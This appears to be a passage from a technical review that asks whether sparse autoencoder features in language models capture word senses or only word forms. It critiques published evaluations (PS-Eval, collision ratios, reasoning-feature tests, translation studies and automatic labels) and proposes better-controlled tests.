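They conclude that accuracy levels off at around 49,152 features. But in layer 6 it was still rising at twice that width, and with 1,112 pairs the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the differences among the widest dictionaries could be noise. Noise is a less likely explanation for the poor results of the narrowest dictionaries, which fit the idea that a dictionary must be wide before it has features for words in particular senses.

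By default, these SAEs were trained on the WiC sentences themselves, so a feature can be fitted to a handful of test sentences. In SAEs trained on general web text, the strongest feature changed less often between the two sentences in a pair. These SAEs had higher recall but lower precision (the share of pairs with the same strongest feature in which the word has the same sense).

Minegishi and colleagues also report that specificity rises in the deeper layers, from about layer 6, and is higher for SAEs trained on the output of attention than for those trained on the residual stream or the MLP output. They infer that deeper layers and attention help the model tell senses apart. That may be true, but specificity also rises whenever the strongest feature becomes less stable, even if the instability has nothing to do with sense, a problem they warn about themselves.

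The attention result shows why it matters. Let $r$ be the share of same-sense pairs with the same strongest feature, and $f$ the share of different-sense pairs with the same strongest feature. With equal numbers of both, the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1 + r + f}$$

The attention SAE had a lower $f$ than the other two but also a lower F1, which is possible only if its $r$ was lower too. Its strongest feature therefore changed more often than theirs, both when the word's sense changed and when it stayed the same.

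### Why the ranking of activation functions is unreliable

Minegishi and colleagues rank activation functions by F1 and conclude that ReLU is best, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. They take this as evidence that designs with a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction don't necessarily represent meaning better.

F1 is flawed because an SAE can score well even if its strongest feature never changes. If the same feature is strongest in every sentence, $r$ and $f$ are both 1 and F1 is 0.667, higher than any of the paper's TopK SAEs scored. The table gives the paper's results for layer 4, with the last two columns calculated from the printed F1 and recall.

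| Activation function | L0 | F1 | Recall ($r$) | $f$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 531 | 0.762 | 90% | 47% | 72% |
| JumpReLU (threshold 0.001) | 729 | 0.667 | 99.5% | 99% | 50% |
| TopK, $k = 384$ | 383 | 0.655 | 62% | 27% | 67% |
| TopK, $k = 192$ | 190 | 0.617 | 75% | 69% | 53% |

The JumpReLU SAE does no better than guessing. Its strongest feature for a given word is almost always the same, whatever the sense. The larger TopK SAE separates senses almost as well as the ReLU SAE in this layer, but its accuracy falls to about 52% in layer 6. The ReLU SAE ranks first on either measure, but the order of the other two depends on the choice of F1. The calculated figures are approximate, since the width comparison gives 66% for what appears to be the same ReLU SAE.

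These SAEs are also barely sparse. Minegishi and colleagues report L0 values from 190 to 831 active features, but the vectors being reconstructed have only 768 entries. Any such vector can be written exactly as a combination of 768 independent directions, so an SAE with 831 active features gains little from a large dictionary. Recent studies tend to use far fewer active features, often 64. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about the SAEs that researchers normally use.

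### Public SAEs

Results for SAEs that other people trained and released are more relevant. Minegishi and colleagues tested three:

| Model | Layer | Same strongest feature, same sense | Same strongest feature, different senses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4 | 94% | 62% | 66% |
| Pythia-70M | 4 | 72% | 68% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 74% | 70% | 52% |

On Gemma-2-2B, the strongest feature carries almost no information about a word's sense. If it is the same in both sentences, the chance that the word has the same sense rises only from 50% to 51%. The gap between 74% and 70% is about one and a half standard errors, so it may be due to chance.

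The strongest feature isn't simply a word-identity feature either, because then both figures would be close to 100%. In more than a quarter of the pairs, something other than the word or its sense determines which feature is strongest.

On GPT-2 small, the test is more informative, but only when the strongest features differ. The senses then differ 86% of the time, whereas when the strongest features are the same, the senses are the same only 60% of the time. This would be expected if many words have a word-identity feature that is stronger than any active sense features, because the test compares only the strongest features.

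Minegishi and colleagues suggest that larger models may have more complex activations, and that SAEs need tuning for each model. But the three SAEs also come from different depths, and the Pythia SAE appears from its name to have been trained on attention output, so the table can't show which of these differences matters.

The models themselves probably don't confuse the senses. Zhou and colleagues asked six open language models whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, using clear-cut pairs made from CoarseWSD-20. On average, the models recognised about 94% of the different-sense pairs. They more often erred by judging the meanings different in pairs labelled as having the same sense. All six models have at least 7 billion parameters, so they are only loosely comparable to Gemma-2-2B. Still, if a model can tell two senses apart but its SAE's strongest feature is the same for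 both, the information is probably either in the SAE's other features or lost by the SAE, and PS-Eval can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Another reason not to rely on top-ranked features is that they can differ between training runs. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much deleting each one worsened a model's predictions. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in a second SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. The cause is a few extremely large activation values, which put 97% of the variance in GPT-2's middle layer along one direction. A TopK SAE can reconstruct that direction from many different sets of features, and each training run produces a different set.

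This doesn't explain the Gemma result. Delisle and Tan found that most top features of Gemma-2-2B did recur, and they ranked features by the effect of deleting them, not by activation. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty were largely unaffected in every model they tested. Still, anyone running PS-Eval on a TopK SAE should train several and check that the scores agree.

### Larger distances between feature vectors

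Minegishi and colleagues also compared whole vectors. For different-sense pairs, the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) was larger between the SAE's feature vectors than between the model's own activations. They conclude that the SAE disentangles the senses.

This comparison has no same-sense control, and an SAE may push apart any two uses of a word, even two in the same sense. Suppose every activation vector is $3c + x$, where $c$ is common to all tokens, $x$ depends on the sentence, and the two are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Two activation vectors whose $x$ parts are also perpendicular have a cosine similarity of $9/10$, so their cosine distance is 0.1. The paper's SAE subtracts its decoder bias before encoding. If that bias equals $3c$, only the $x$ parts remain, and the distance between them is 1. This tenfold increase doesn't require the SAE to have learned anything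 about senses.

Something like this probably happens in real models, where a few dimensions often dominate the cosine similarity between activations. A better measure would be to subtract the average distance for same-sense pairs from the average distance for different-sense pairs, before and after the SAE. The dataset already has the 556 same-sense pairs needed.

### The collision analysis

Unlike PS-Eval, the collision ratio takes in all the features that are regularly active for a word. Ait Hou and Hwa computed it for public GPT-2 small SAEs of two widths, about 32,000 and 128,000 features. The counts are averages per word:

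| Layer | Ratio (32k) | Ratio (128k) | Sense-blind (32k) | Sense-blind (128k) | Active (32k) | Active (128k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7% | 32.6% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 33.6 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 29.1% | 31.3% | 7.4 | 7.6 | 27.8 | 26.4 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 25.7% | 4.3 | 4.4 | 21.3 | 20.0 |
| 8 | 17.7% | 22.4% | 2.7 | 2.6 | 18.6 | 15.2 |
| 11 | 28.9% | 25.9% | 3.9 | 2.9 | 18.4 | 15.2 |

The reported ratios differ from those calculated from the averages beside them. In layer 8, for example, 2.7 divided by 18.6 is 14.5%, but the reported ratio is 17.7%. Ait Hou and Hwa probably averaged each word's own ratio, which gives words with few active features as much weight as words with many. On Pythia-410M, with SAEs of about 65,000 features, the ratios ran from 19% to 36%, which accounts for the upper end of their headline range of 18% to 36%.

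They conclude that SAEs don't resolve the confusion between word form and concept. The ratio can't support that on its own, because a dictionary that separates form and meaning perfectly can score 33%, as the worked example showed. They also describe the sense-blind features inconsistently, saying in one place that these features "blend" two senses and in another that they are monosemantic for a word form. A dictionary needs features that cleanly represent word forms to keep form apart from meaning.

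In both SAEs, the ratio falls until layer 8 and is higher again in layer 11. Scott and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2's residual stream, where the two uses of an ambiguous word were furthest apart in the middle layers. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) reports that they found the same in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. Results from two quite different methods therefore suggest that the middle layers are the best place to look for sense features. The rise in specificity that PS-Eval finds in the last layers fits this less well, but it may partly reflect less stable features.

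The lack of change with width is more surprising. If wider dictionaries tend to split a word's feature into one feature per sense, the ratio should fall as the dictionary grows. Instead, it rose slightly in four of the five layers when the dictionary was four times as wide. In layer 8, the number of sense-blind features hardly changed, from 2.7 to 2.6, while the number of active features fell from 18.6 to 15.2.

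Some of the classifications are also wrong by chance. With $n$ sentences for each sense, the standard error of Cohen's d for a feature with no preference is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

which is 0.45 for 10 sentences. The cut-off of 0.5 is therefore only about one standard error from zero, which is why so many features with no preference miss it. In the other direction, a feature with a true d of 1, which is a sizeable preference, will fall below 0.5 about one time in seven. These errors partly cancel out in an average over many words, but they make the label unreliable for any one feature and word.

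### Feature 5132 and other dense features

Feature 5132, which Ait Hou and Hwa present as an example of lexical form, comes from layer 8 of the 32k SAE. Neuronpedia describes it as a feature for intensifying adjectives and adverbs, but that description doesn't cover the 232 words for which the feature is sense-blind, such as "kick" and "cell".

Feature 5132 can't identify any of those words, because it fires on 47.5% of all inputs. If "bank" made up one in 10,000 tokens and the feature fired on every "bank", the chance that a token is "bank" when the feature is active would still be only about one in 4,750.

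A feature that fired at random would also be expected to give a figure of about 232. If it fired on 47.5% of tokens and were tested on 10 sentences per sense, it would count as sense-blind for roughly 220 to 280 of the 407 words, depending on whether it had to pass the 30% firing cut-off in both senses or only one.

Features like this can make up a good part of the collision ratio. Feature 5132 alone contributes an average of 0.57 sense-blind features per word across the 407 words, about a fifth of the total of 2.7 for its layer and SAE. Five such features would account for the whole total. The ratio for layer 8 might therefore depend mostly on a few features that fire nearly everywhere, and very little on features for particular words.

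Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense features, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, are a fault of SAE training. They mainly studied GemmaScope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. When they removed the directions of an SAE's dense features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, it learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other features, the new SAE did learn dense ones. Dense features therefore seem to reflect something in the activations themselves, which would help explain why Ait Hou and Hwa found about as many sense-blind features in the wider SAE.

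Dense features also tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. SAE feature activations can't be negative, so covering both ends of one axis takes two features. Most features that fire on more than 30% of tokens have such a partner, and Sun and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-2. If both features in a pair are active often enough for a word, one axis can add two features to the sense-blind count.

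Sun and colleagues sorted many of the dense features into classes. Some track the position in a sentence or paragraph, some affect how confident the model is in its next prediction, and some promote next tokens that begin with a certain letter. Another class responds to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which they call meaningful words, as opposed to words like "the" and "in". Feature 5132 would fit this class, because all 407 of Ait Hou and Hwa's words are nouns or verbs. However, Sun and colleagues found this class mostly in early layers, and feature 5132 is two thirds of the way through GPT-2. They also could explain fewer than half of the dense features they looked at, so feature 5132 may well be something else.

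Dense features can also cause the opposite error. Some in the middle layers seem to follow whatever topic a text is currently on. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues strengthened one member of such a pair, the model's continuation often moved towards the topic that the feature had followed in that text. The effect was usually unclear when judged against examples from other texts. A feature like this could, by chance, be far more active on the topics of the lender sentences than on those of the riverside ones, and so be mistaken for a feature of the lender sense.

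### Features that do merge two uses of a word

Work on single words has found better examples of sense-blind features, which, unlike feature 5132, are tied to particular words. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) describes a feature in an SAE for GPT-2 large that fires on "too" whether it means "excessively" or "also". Another fires on "let" in three uses: "Let's go", "Let me now turn to" and letting someone do something. In an SAE for Gemma-2-9B, one feature fires on "cookies" in both the baking and the web-browsing sense.

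Levinson also trained a second SAE on the same activations with a different objective, and it had separate features for the two uses of "too". The model's activations therefore distinguish these uses, even though none of the features Levinson examined in the first SAE did. A feature in one SAE that doesn't distinguish a word's senses doesn't show that the model has merged them.

The separation in the second SAE was only partial. Its two "too" features have correlations of 0.71 and 0.80 with the merged feature. The squares of those correlations add up to 1.14. They couldn't add up to much more than 1 if the two features never fired on the same token, so both must be active on some tokens. The merged feature was also easier to describe. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well a written description identifies real examples, it scored 0.73, while the separate features scored 0.68 and 0.17.

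### A better test

The simplest improvement on PS-Eval is to use more than one feature. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this with an SAE trained on the model's output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, instead of the usual activations. The SAE expresses each row as a sum of a few features. For example, the row for "bug" uses features for insects and software defects, and also features for spelling and capital letters.

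They gave the model a prompt built around a sentence from CoarseWSD-20 and looked at the score for the ambiguous word as the next token. Feature $i$ contributes

$$c_i = z_i\,(h^{T} d_i)$$

to that score, where $h$ is the model's final activation vector, $d_i$ is the feature's direction and $z_i$ is its weight in the word's row. For a given word, $z_i$ and $d_i$ are fixed, so only $h$ changes with the context. For each sense, they used training sentences to pick the eight features whose contributions differed most between that sense and the others. They then assigned each test sentence to the sense whose eight features added up to the most. The table gives balanced accuracy, which weights all senses of a word equally:

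| | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight features per sense | 89.9% | 92.3% | 79.8% |
| Same method, shuffled sense labels | 40.8% | 40.7% | 42.2% |
| All features | 94.7% | 97.0% | 89.2% |
| Full activation vector | 95.8% | 97.1% | 92.0% |

A few features per sense thus carry most of the information, and the method does no better than guessing when the labels are shuffled. This is good evidence that researchers can use sparse features to tell senses apart if they look beyond the strongest one. It doesn't show that an ordinary SAE has a feature for each sense, because these features describe output tokens and $c_i$, which measures alignment with a direction, isn't sparse.

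The same design would work on an ordinary SAE. A researcher would record every active feature at the ambiguous word, use one set of sentences to choose the features for each sense, and test them on another set. More sentences would also make Cohen's d more reliable. With 46 sentences for each sense, as many as CoarseWSD-20 has for the riverside sense of "bank", about 2% of features with no preference for either sense would have a d above 0.5, compared with 28% for 10 sentences.

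The test should also check how specific each feature is to the word. One simple measure is

$$\text{lift} = \frac{P(\text{feature active} \mid \text{word})}{P(\text{feature active})}$$

For feature 5132, the lift can't exceed $1/0.475 \approx 2.1$ for any word. A feature that fires on every "bank" and nothing else would have a lift of 10,000 if "bank" is one token in 10,000. A sense-blind feature with a high lift is a good candidate for a word-identity feature, while one with a lift near 1 carries no information about the word.

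When features predict a category, we also need to check what they have in common. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) points out that one feature per word can cover a small grammatical class with a few fixed words, without any feature for the class itself. A feature that predicts a word's sense without representing it is probably tracking the topic. A feature for financial news will predict the lender sense of "bank" very well, but it will also fire on "Tuesday" in the same article. Measuring the feature's activation on other words in the same sentences would show this.

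The collision ratio has no baseline, but recomputing it with shuffled sense labels would provide one. Sentences from the same document should share a label after shuffling. Otherwise, the shuffling will break up differences in topic that the real labels preserve.

The baseline could vary widely depending on what counts as firing for both senses. Suppose features fire at random on 30% of sentences, there are 10 sentences per sense, and we keep the features that pass the 30% cut-off in at least one sense. About 65% of them will be sense-blind if firing once in each sense is enough to count, but only about 20% if a feature has to pass the cut-off in both. Ait Hou and Hwa's 18% to 36% would mean that most active features respond to the sense or to something that goes with it if the baseline is 65%, but would be no evidence that the features respond to sense if it is 20%.

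## Testing whether features respond to one meaning in different words

A feature that fires only on "bank" in the sense of a lender separates that word's senses perfectly, but it doesn't fire on "lender". To find features that respond to meaning, a researcher has to change the words and keep the meaning. Synonyms change one word, paraphrases change most of a passage, and translations change nearly every word, so a feature that depends on word form is less likely to pass each successive test.

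### Synonyms

The simplest test replaces one word with a near-synonym, as in "She repaid her debt to the lender" and "She repaid her debt to the creditor". In a left-to-right model, the activations before the last word are identical, so any difference at that word comes from the swap.

However, the shared context alone can activate a feature. A feature for debt might fire at the last word of both sentences and also in "She repaid her debt to the neighbour". The test therefore needs that third sentence as a control. A feature for lenders should fire in the first two sentences but not in the third.

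A feature that responds to synonyms may still only cover a short list of words. Synonyms have somewhat more similar embeddings than unrelated words do, so one feature could respond to both "lender" and "creditor" before the model has used any context. Testing the feature on a phrase such as "the people who financed her house" would show whether it responds to more than the words on that list.

A feature's failure to fire on a synonym is also ambiguous. Feature absorption may keep a general feature from firing on "lender". A rarer synonym may also split into several tokens, and the feature might fire on one the researcher didn't check.

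Few published studies have tested SAE features on synonyms. Ait Hou and Hwa used synonym pairs to compare whole MLP activations, but they calculated their collision ratio for SAE features only on sentences that share a word.

### Similar texts and paraphrases

A paraphrase test checks whether a feature stays active when someone rewords a whole passage. Dense features would often pass because they are active on a large share of text, so a feature's activation must also change when the meaning changes. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) includes both requirements in its training objective.

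In a related test, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*) gave a language model 15 snippets that activate a feature and asked for ten new texts like them. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. The method uses no written description of the feature, so a bad description can't distort the result.

The sensitivity test covered 2,061 features from a GemmaScope SAE with about a million features. Most scored well, but of the 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth. Each feature was tested on only ten texts, so chance could explain some of the low scores. If every feature had a true sensitivity of 80%, about 44 of the 1,347 would still score 50% or less, but chance couldn't explain the 23 that scored 20% or less. Poor texts don't seem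 to be the cause either. Human raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples.

Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider, which is what we'd expect if wide dictionaries divide a meaning among narrower features.

High sensitivity doesn't show that a feature tracks meaning, though, because the new texts can contain the same word. In Tian and colleagues' illustration, a feature fires on "watermelon" and every new text contains that word, so a feature that detects only the word would get a perfect score.

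### Do "reasoning features" respond to reasoning?

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a much stricter test. Other researchers had found features that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text and had called them reasoning features. Ma and colleagues tested whether such features respond to the reasoning or to words that often accompany it, such as "wait" and "therefore".

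They took 1,000 texts of up to 64 tokens from each of three sources: worked solutions to hard mathematics problems, step-by-step answers to general questions, and ordinary web text. For each text, they recorded each feature's highest activation on any token. They computed Cohen's d for these activations between each kind of reasoning text and the web text, and kept the 100 features with the highest values. They did this for both kinds of reasoning text at three layers of Gemma-3-12B, three of Gemma-3-4B and one of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for a total of 14 settings.

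The average d of these candidates was between 0.68 and 1.04, so a typical candidate's activations on the two kinds of text overlapped a lot, and many candidates were fairly poor detectors of reasoning to begin with.

The next step was to insert trigger tokens into unrelated text. For each candidate, they ranked the tokens in the reasoning texts by how strongly the feature fired on them. They inserted three of the top ten into 500 ordinary texts, either at the start, scattered through the text or in place of random words. They also tried frequent sequences of two or three tokens, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them. They classified each feature by whichever method raised its activation most. The table adds up their counts for the 14 settings:

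| Largest effect of inserted tokens | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Large (d of 0.8 or more) | 614 | 44% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 167 | 12% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 255 | 18% |
| Negligible | 364 | 26% |

Across the settings, 45–90% of candidates showed at least a small effect. Further experiments with other models and ranking methods widened this range to 43–96%. In two Gemma 2 models, 1–8% of candidates showed a large effect, compared with 23–66% in the Gemma 3 models, so the result depends considerably on the model and its SAE.

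Ma and colleagues conclude that most candidates are driven by superficial word patterns. That's a reasonable reading of the large effects, but a d of 0.2 is a small shift, and they report no control that inserts tokens unrelated to the feature. Any odd insertion might raise some activations. They also report that, for layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, insertion raised activations to the level seen on reasoning text. This is true of the mean, which rose from 417 to 550, against 558 for reasoning text, but the median rose only from 26 to 69, against 144.

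They also offer a theoretical reason to expect this result. Suppose reasoning text always contains the same cue word, which has one direction, while the rest of the activation varies with the wording and is spread over many directions. For perpendicular dictionary directions, the L1 penalty shrinks each coordinate $x_i$ to

$$z_i = \text{sign}(x_i)\,\max(|x_i| - \lambda/2,\ 0)$$

Suppose the cue and the varying part each have a length of about 1, and the varying part is spread randomly over 100 directions, so each of its coordinates has a typical size of 0.1. If $\lambda/2$ is 0.2, the cue keeps 64% of its squared length and the varying part keeps about 1%.

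This argument assumes that reasoning has no fixed direction of its own. If it does have one, the penalty applies to it just as it would to a word's direction of the same strength. So the argument seems more worrying for broad behaviours like reasoning than for concrete meanings like "lender", which plausibly do have a direction.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

Ma and colleagues next tested 248 of the 364 candidates that had barely responded to inserted tokens. They showed Gemini 3 Pro a feature's strongest tokens and texts and asked it what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

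- A false positive is a text without reasoning that fits the proposed pattern. It counts if the feature's activation exceeds half its maximum on the reasoning texts.
- A false negative is a paraphrase of a reasoning text that had activated the feature strongly. It counts if the activation stays below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini wrote five of each per round for up to ten rounds, stopping early once three of each had worked, and then gave a final verdict on the feature. None of the 248 features was judged to be a genuine reasoning feature, nor was any of the 126 tested in the further experiments.

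This is good evidence against calling these features "reasoning features", but weaker evidence that they track words. One false positive begins "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated." This is a plan for a practical task, so a planning feature should fire on it. Some of the paraphrases also lose the reasoning. One replaces reasoning about how to answer the question with theclaim that "Ethical risks in AI development are most prominent in the data collection phase". A planning feature should not fire on that claim. In these cases, the feature may track a meaning other than the one on its label.

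The result also doesn't show that the models lack an internal representation of reasoning. Ma and colleagues tested features one at a time, and only those picked by their difference in activation. They acknowledge that the relevant information may be spread over many features.

They also amplified three candidate features while Gemma-3-12B answered science questions, adding each at twice its maximum activation. Accuracy fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. This drop is weak evidence about what the features represent, because adding any feature that strongly could disrupt the model.

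### One feature through the full test

Feature 1148 in layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B is a clearer example. In all three of its published top examples, the writer plans to "break down" a problem, a process or an answer. The feature could be responding to that phrase or to the idea of dividing a problem into parts.

Gemini wrote texts about a software update, a safety manual and an audit, all containing "break down", and the feature fired on all three. Gemini also rewrote the planning texts without the phrase. The feature barely fired on the three paraphrases, even though one of them clearly keeps the idea with "I will split the big task into smaller bits".

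Both error rates are 3 out of 3, or 100%, but Ma and colleagues selected these texts because they produced errors. Most features for which they report the number of rounds needed at most two. If this feature took two rounds, Gemini had written ten texts of each kind and at least three of each had produced errors, so the error rate across all ten could be anywhere from 30% to 100% for each kind.

The texts have other problems. All three false positives also contain "thoroughly" and a form of "categorize", so any of these words might have activated the feature. One describes breaking down "complex options into distinct panels", which still means dividing something into parts. Two of the three paraphrases are nearly identical.

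A fairer test would fix the number of texts in advance and vary the phrase and the meaning separately. The last column here is invented to show the calculation:

| Example text | Has the phrase | Has the meaning | Active, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let's break down the problem | yes | yes | 48 |
| Old buses break down in winter | yes | no | 40 |
| Let's take the problem one part at a time | no | yes | 5 |
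| The bus left at noon | no | no | 1 |

The false-positive rate is the share of texts without the property that activate the feature, and the false-negative rate is the share of texts with the property that don't. If the feature is supposed to track the meaning, they are

$$\text{FP} = \frac{40 + 1}{100} = 41\%, \qquad \text{FN} = \frac{2 + 45}{100} = 47\%$$

If it is supposed to track the phrase, they are

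$$\text{FP} = \frac{5 + 1}{100} = 6\%, \qquad \text{FN} = \frac{2 + 10}{100} = 12\%$$

The phrase is clearly the better explanation. The top and bottom rows alone would not show this, because both explanations would have a false-positive rate of 2% and a false-negative rate of 4%.

### Translations

A sentence and its translation share almost no word forms, apart from names, numbers, loanwords and punctuation. The best-known early evidence comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024). They trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and reported that many features respond to the same concept in several languages. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, one feature fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although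 the SAE was trained only on activations from text.

The pictures are especially good evidence because a photograph of a bridge needn't contain any words. But Templeton and colleagues chose their main examples because they were easy to interpret. They also measured how often the concept was present when a feature fired strongly, not how often the feature fired when the concept was present. We therefore can't tell from their examples how often a feature fails to fire when its concept appears in another language.

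In 2025, Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" when asked in English, French and Chinese. The study used cross-layer transcoders, which predict the output of MLP blocks in several layers at once. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active in each language, but the overlap was incomplete. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, and only 10 were among the most influential on all three.

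The researchers then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym in the right language each time. This is stronger evidence than shared activation because it shows that the features have the same effect in each language. However, the researchers had to set the replacement features to about six times their normal strength.

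The researchers also compared the features active on paragraphs with those active on their translations, using unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Features in the middle layers were the most widely shared between languages, while those near the start and end were mostly specific to one language. The proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages. They also found very similar features across languages, with language-specific decoding.

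The baseline matters because features often fire on both a text and its translation for reasons unrelated to meaning. For example, a feature that fires at random on 5% of tokens will fire at least once in 79% of 30-token sentences, and in both sentences of 62% of translated pairs.

Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, show how common this problem is. At a layer about 90% of the way through Llama-3.1-8B, they looked for features that fired in all 100 sentences of a given language. Nearly all of these also fired in all 100 sequences of random tokens. Excluding those usually left fewer than five features per language, and the strongest one fired almost only on its own language. Deleting the top two made the model worse at that language and hardly affected the others, but deleting the English features had almost no effect.

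A feature's language can be much easier to establish than its meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) finds most language-specific features in the middle to late layers and uses them to identify languages about as well as fastText, a standard classifier. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) compares 1,000 English sentences with their translations in Gemma 2 models and picks the three features whose average activation differs most between the languages. Because the sentences are matched in meaning, these differences mostly reflect language. Looking for features that show no difference wouldn't reliably find meaning features, because a feature that never fires also shows no difference.

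Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, tried to separate language from content in Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. They took passages that the model translates well in one direction and badly in another. One layer at a time, they copied the residual-stream vector at the last token of the prompt that succeeded into the prompt that failed. At layers 15 and 16, the copied vector could switch the output to English even if it came from a different passage. From layer 17, a vector from the same passage worked better than one from another passage, which suggests that content had become available. For target languages other than English, copying the vector mostly did not work until layers 22 to 24.

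SAE features captured the switch to English poorly. The 50 best features accounted for 80% of the switch's direction at layer 13 but only 48% at layer 15. Adding or removing hand-checked features did not change the output language, but copying the whole vector made 76% to 97% of outputs English. This fits Wong and colleagues' finding that English has few features of its own.

For closely related languages, such as Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk, features captured 91% to 95% of the difference at layers 24 and 25. But changing these features didn't change the language, and copying the whole vector rarely did. A feature can evidently indicate a language without controlling it at that position.

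The evidence about content is less clear. Qian and Scherrer took the copied vector and removed the features specific to one passage. Translations got worse when they did this at layer 17 or later. At layer 28, the score fell by 18 points on chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a 100-point scale. They conclude that these features carry the content. However, removing the same amount of activation from random features made translations even worse at every layer.

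The quality of the SAE also limits such studies. At the copied position, the Gemma SAEs scored 0.90 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect reconstruction, while LlamaScope scored only 0.26 to 0.55. Wong and colleagues counted features using LlamaScope, so their counts may describe only part of what Llama represents.

None of these experiments tests translation and ambiguity together. An experiment could do this with a word whose senses have different translations. In French, for example, "bank" is "banque" when it means a lender and "rive" when it means a riverside. If a feature fired on "banque" and on "bank" in the lender sense, but not on "rive" or on "bank" in the riverside sense, it would be hard to explain as a feature for a word.

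### How reliable are automatic labels?

Most SAE features have a label that a language model wrote after reading the texts that activate the feature most strongly. These labels can omit most of what a feature does, as with feature 5132, or describe a meaning when a single word would explain the activations, as with the "trainers" feature from an untrained network.

The usual way to check a feature's label is to predict from the label alone where the feature fires. This rarely shows whether the feature responds to a word or to the word's common meaning. Suppose a feature fires on every use of "bank", and 4% of those uses refer to riversides. On equal numbers of active texts and inactive texts without the word, predictions from the label "the word bank" would be right 100% of the time, and predictions from "banks that lend money" would be right 98% of the time. Noise in the scoring could easily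 hide that 2-point difference.

A feature's top examples also don't represent its weaker ones. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature are nearly all about that bridge, but weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the bridge is irrelevant most of the time the feature is active, so the name gives a false sense of security. Tian and colleagues also found that adding automatic feature descriptions to their prompts made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

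Labels can also be too narrow. Gemini labeled feature 13118, another of Ma and colleagues' candidates, as responding to words such as "separately" and "individually". Neither word appears in the feature's three published top examples, which are about dealing with challenges or sums one step at a time. All the false positives contain both words, so we can't tell from them whether either word alone is enough to activate the feature.

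A label may even name the wrong words. Feature 13167 is labeled as detecting "First, I need to", but all three of its top examples also contain "the core", as in "the core issue", and one of its false positives is about removing the core of an apple. The label may still be right, since Gemini's input included the activation at each token. A simple check would be to test the feature on a sentence that contains "First, I need to" but not "core".

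Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, improve on the usual procedure by showing the labelling model texts from across the feature's whole range of activation, including texts that don't activate it. A model then uses the label to predict how strongly each of 50 texts activates the feature, and they keep the feature only if the rank correlation between the predicted and true levels is at least 0.7. This should catch labels that fit only the strongest examples. But the texts still come from ordinary documents, where a word and its usual meaning nearly always appear together, so a label can pass even if it describes the meaning when the feature responds to the word, or the reverse.

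## Training dictionaries to favour meaning over wording

Many features in an ordinary dictionary respond to particular words, because word identity makes up so much of each activation vector. Researchers have tried to change this by supplying the word's identity from outside the dictionary, by rewarding features that stay active from one token to the next, or by training on averages over whole passages. One group did the opposite and tied features more closely to words. These changes clearly affect what the features respond to, but most of the evidence concerns the topic of a text, and none of the main experiments uses ambiguous words with labelled senses.

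### A separate vector for each token

The Tokenized SAE of Dooms and Wilhelm adds a lookup table to the decoder, with one learned vector $\ell_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + \ell_t$$

The encoder stays the same and still receives the full activation. When the token is "bank", its lookup vector is added directly to the reconstruction, and the features only have to supply the rest. In the earlier example, where the vector at "bank" was $3u + s$, a lookup vector of $3u$ leaves only $s$ for the features to reconstruct.

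Each lookup vector starts as the activation that its token produces when only a start marker precedes it. Training then adjusts the vector at a higher learning rate than the rest of the SAE, because each token appears rarely.

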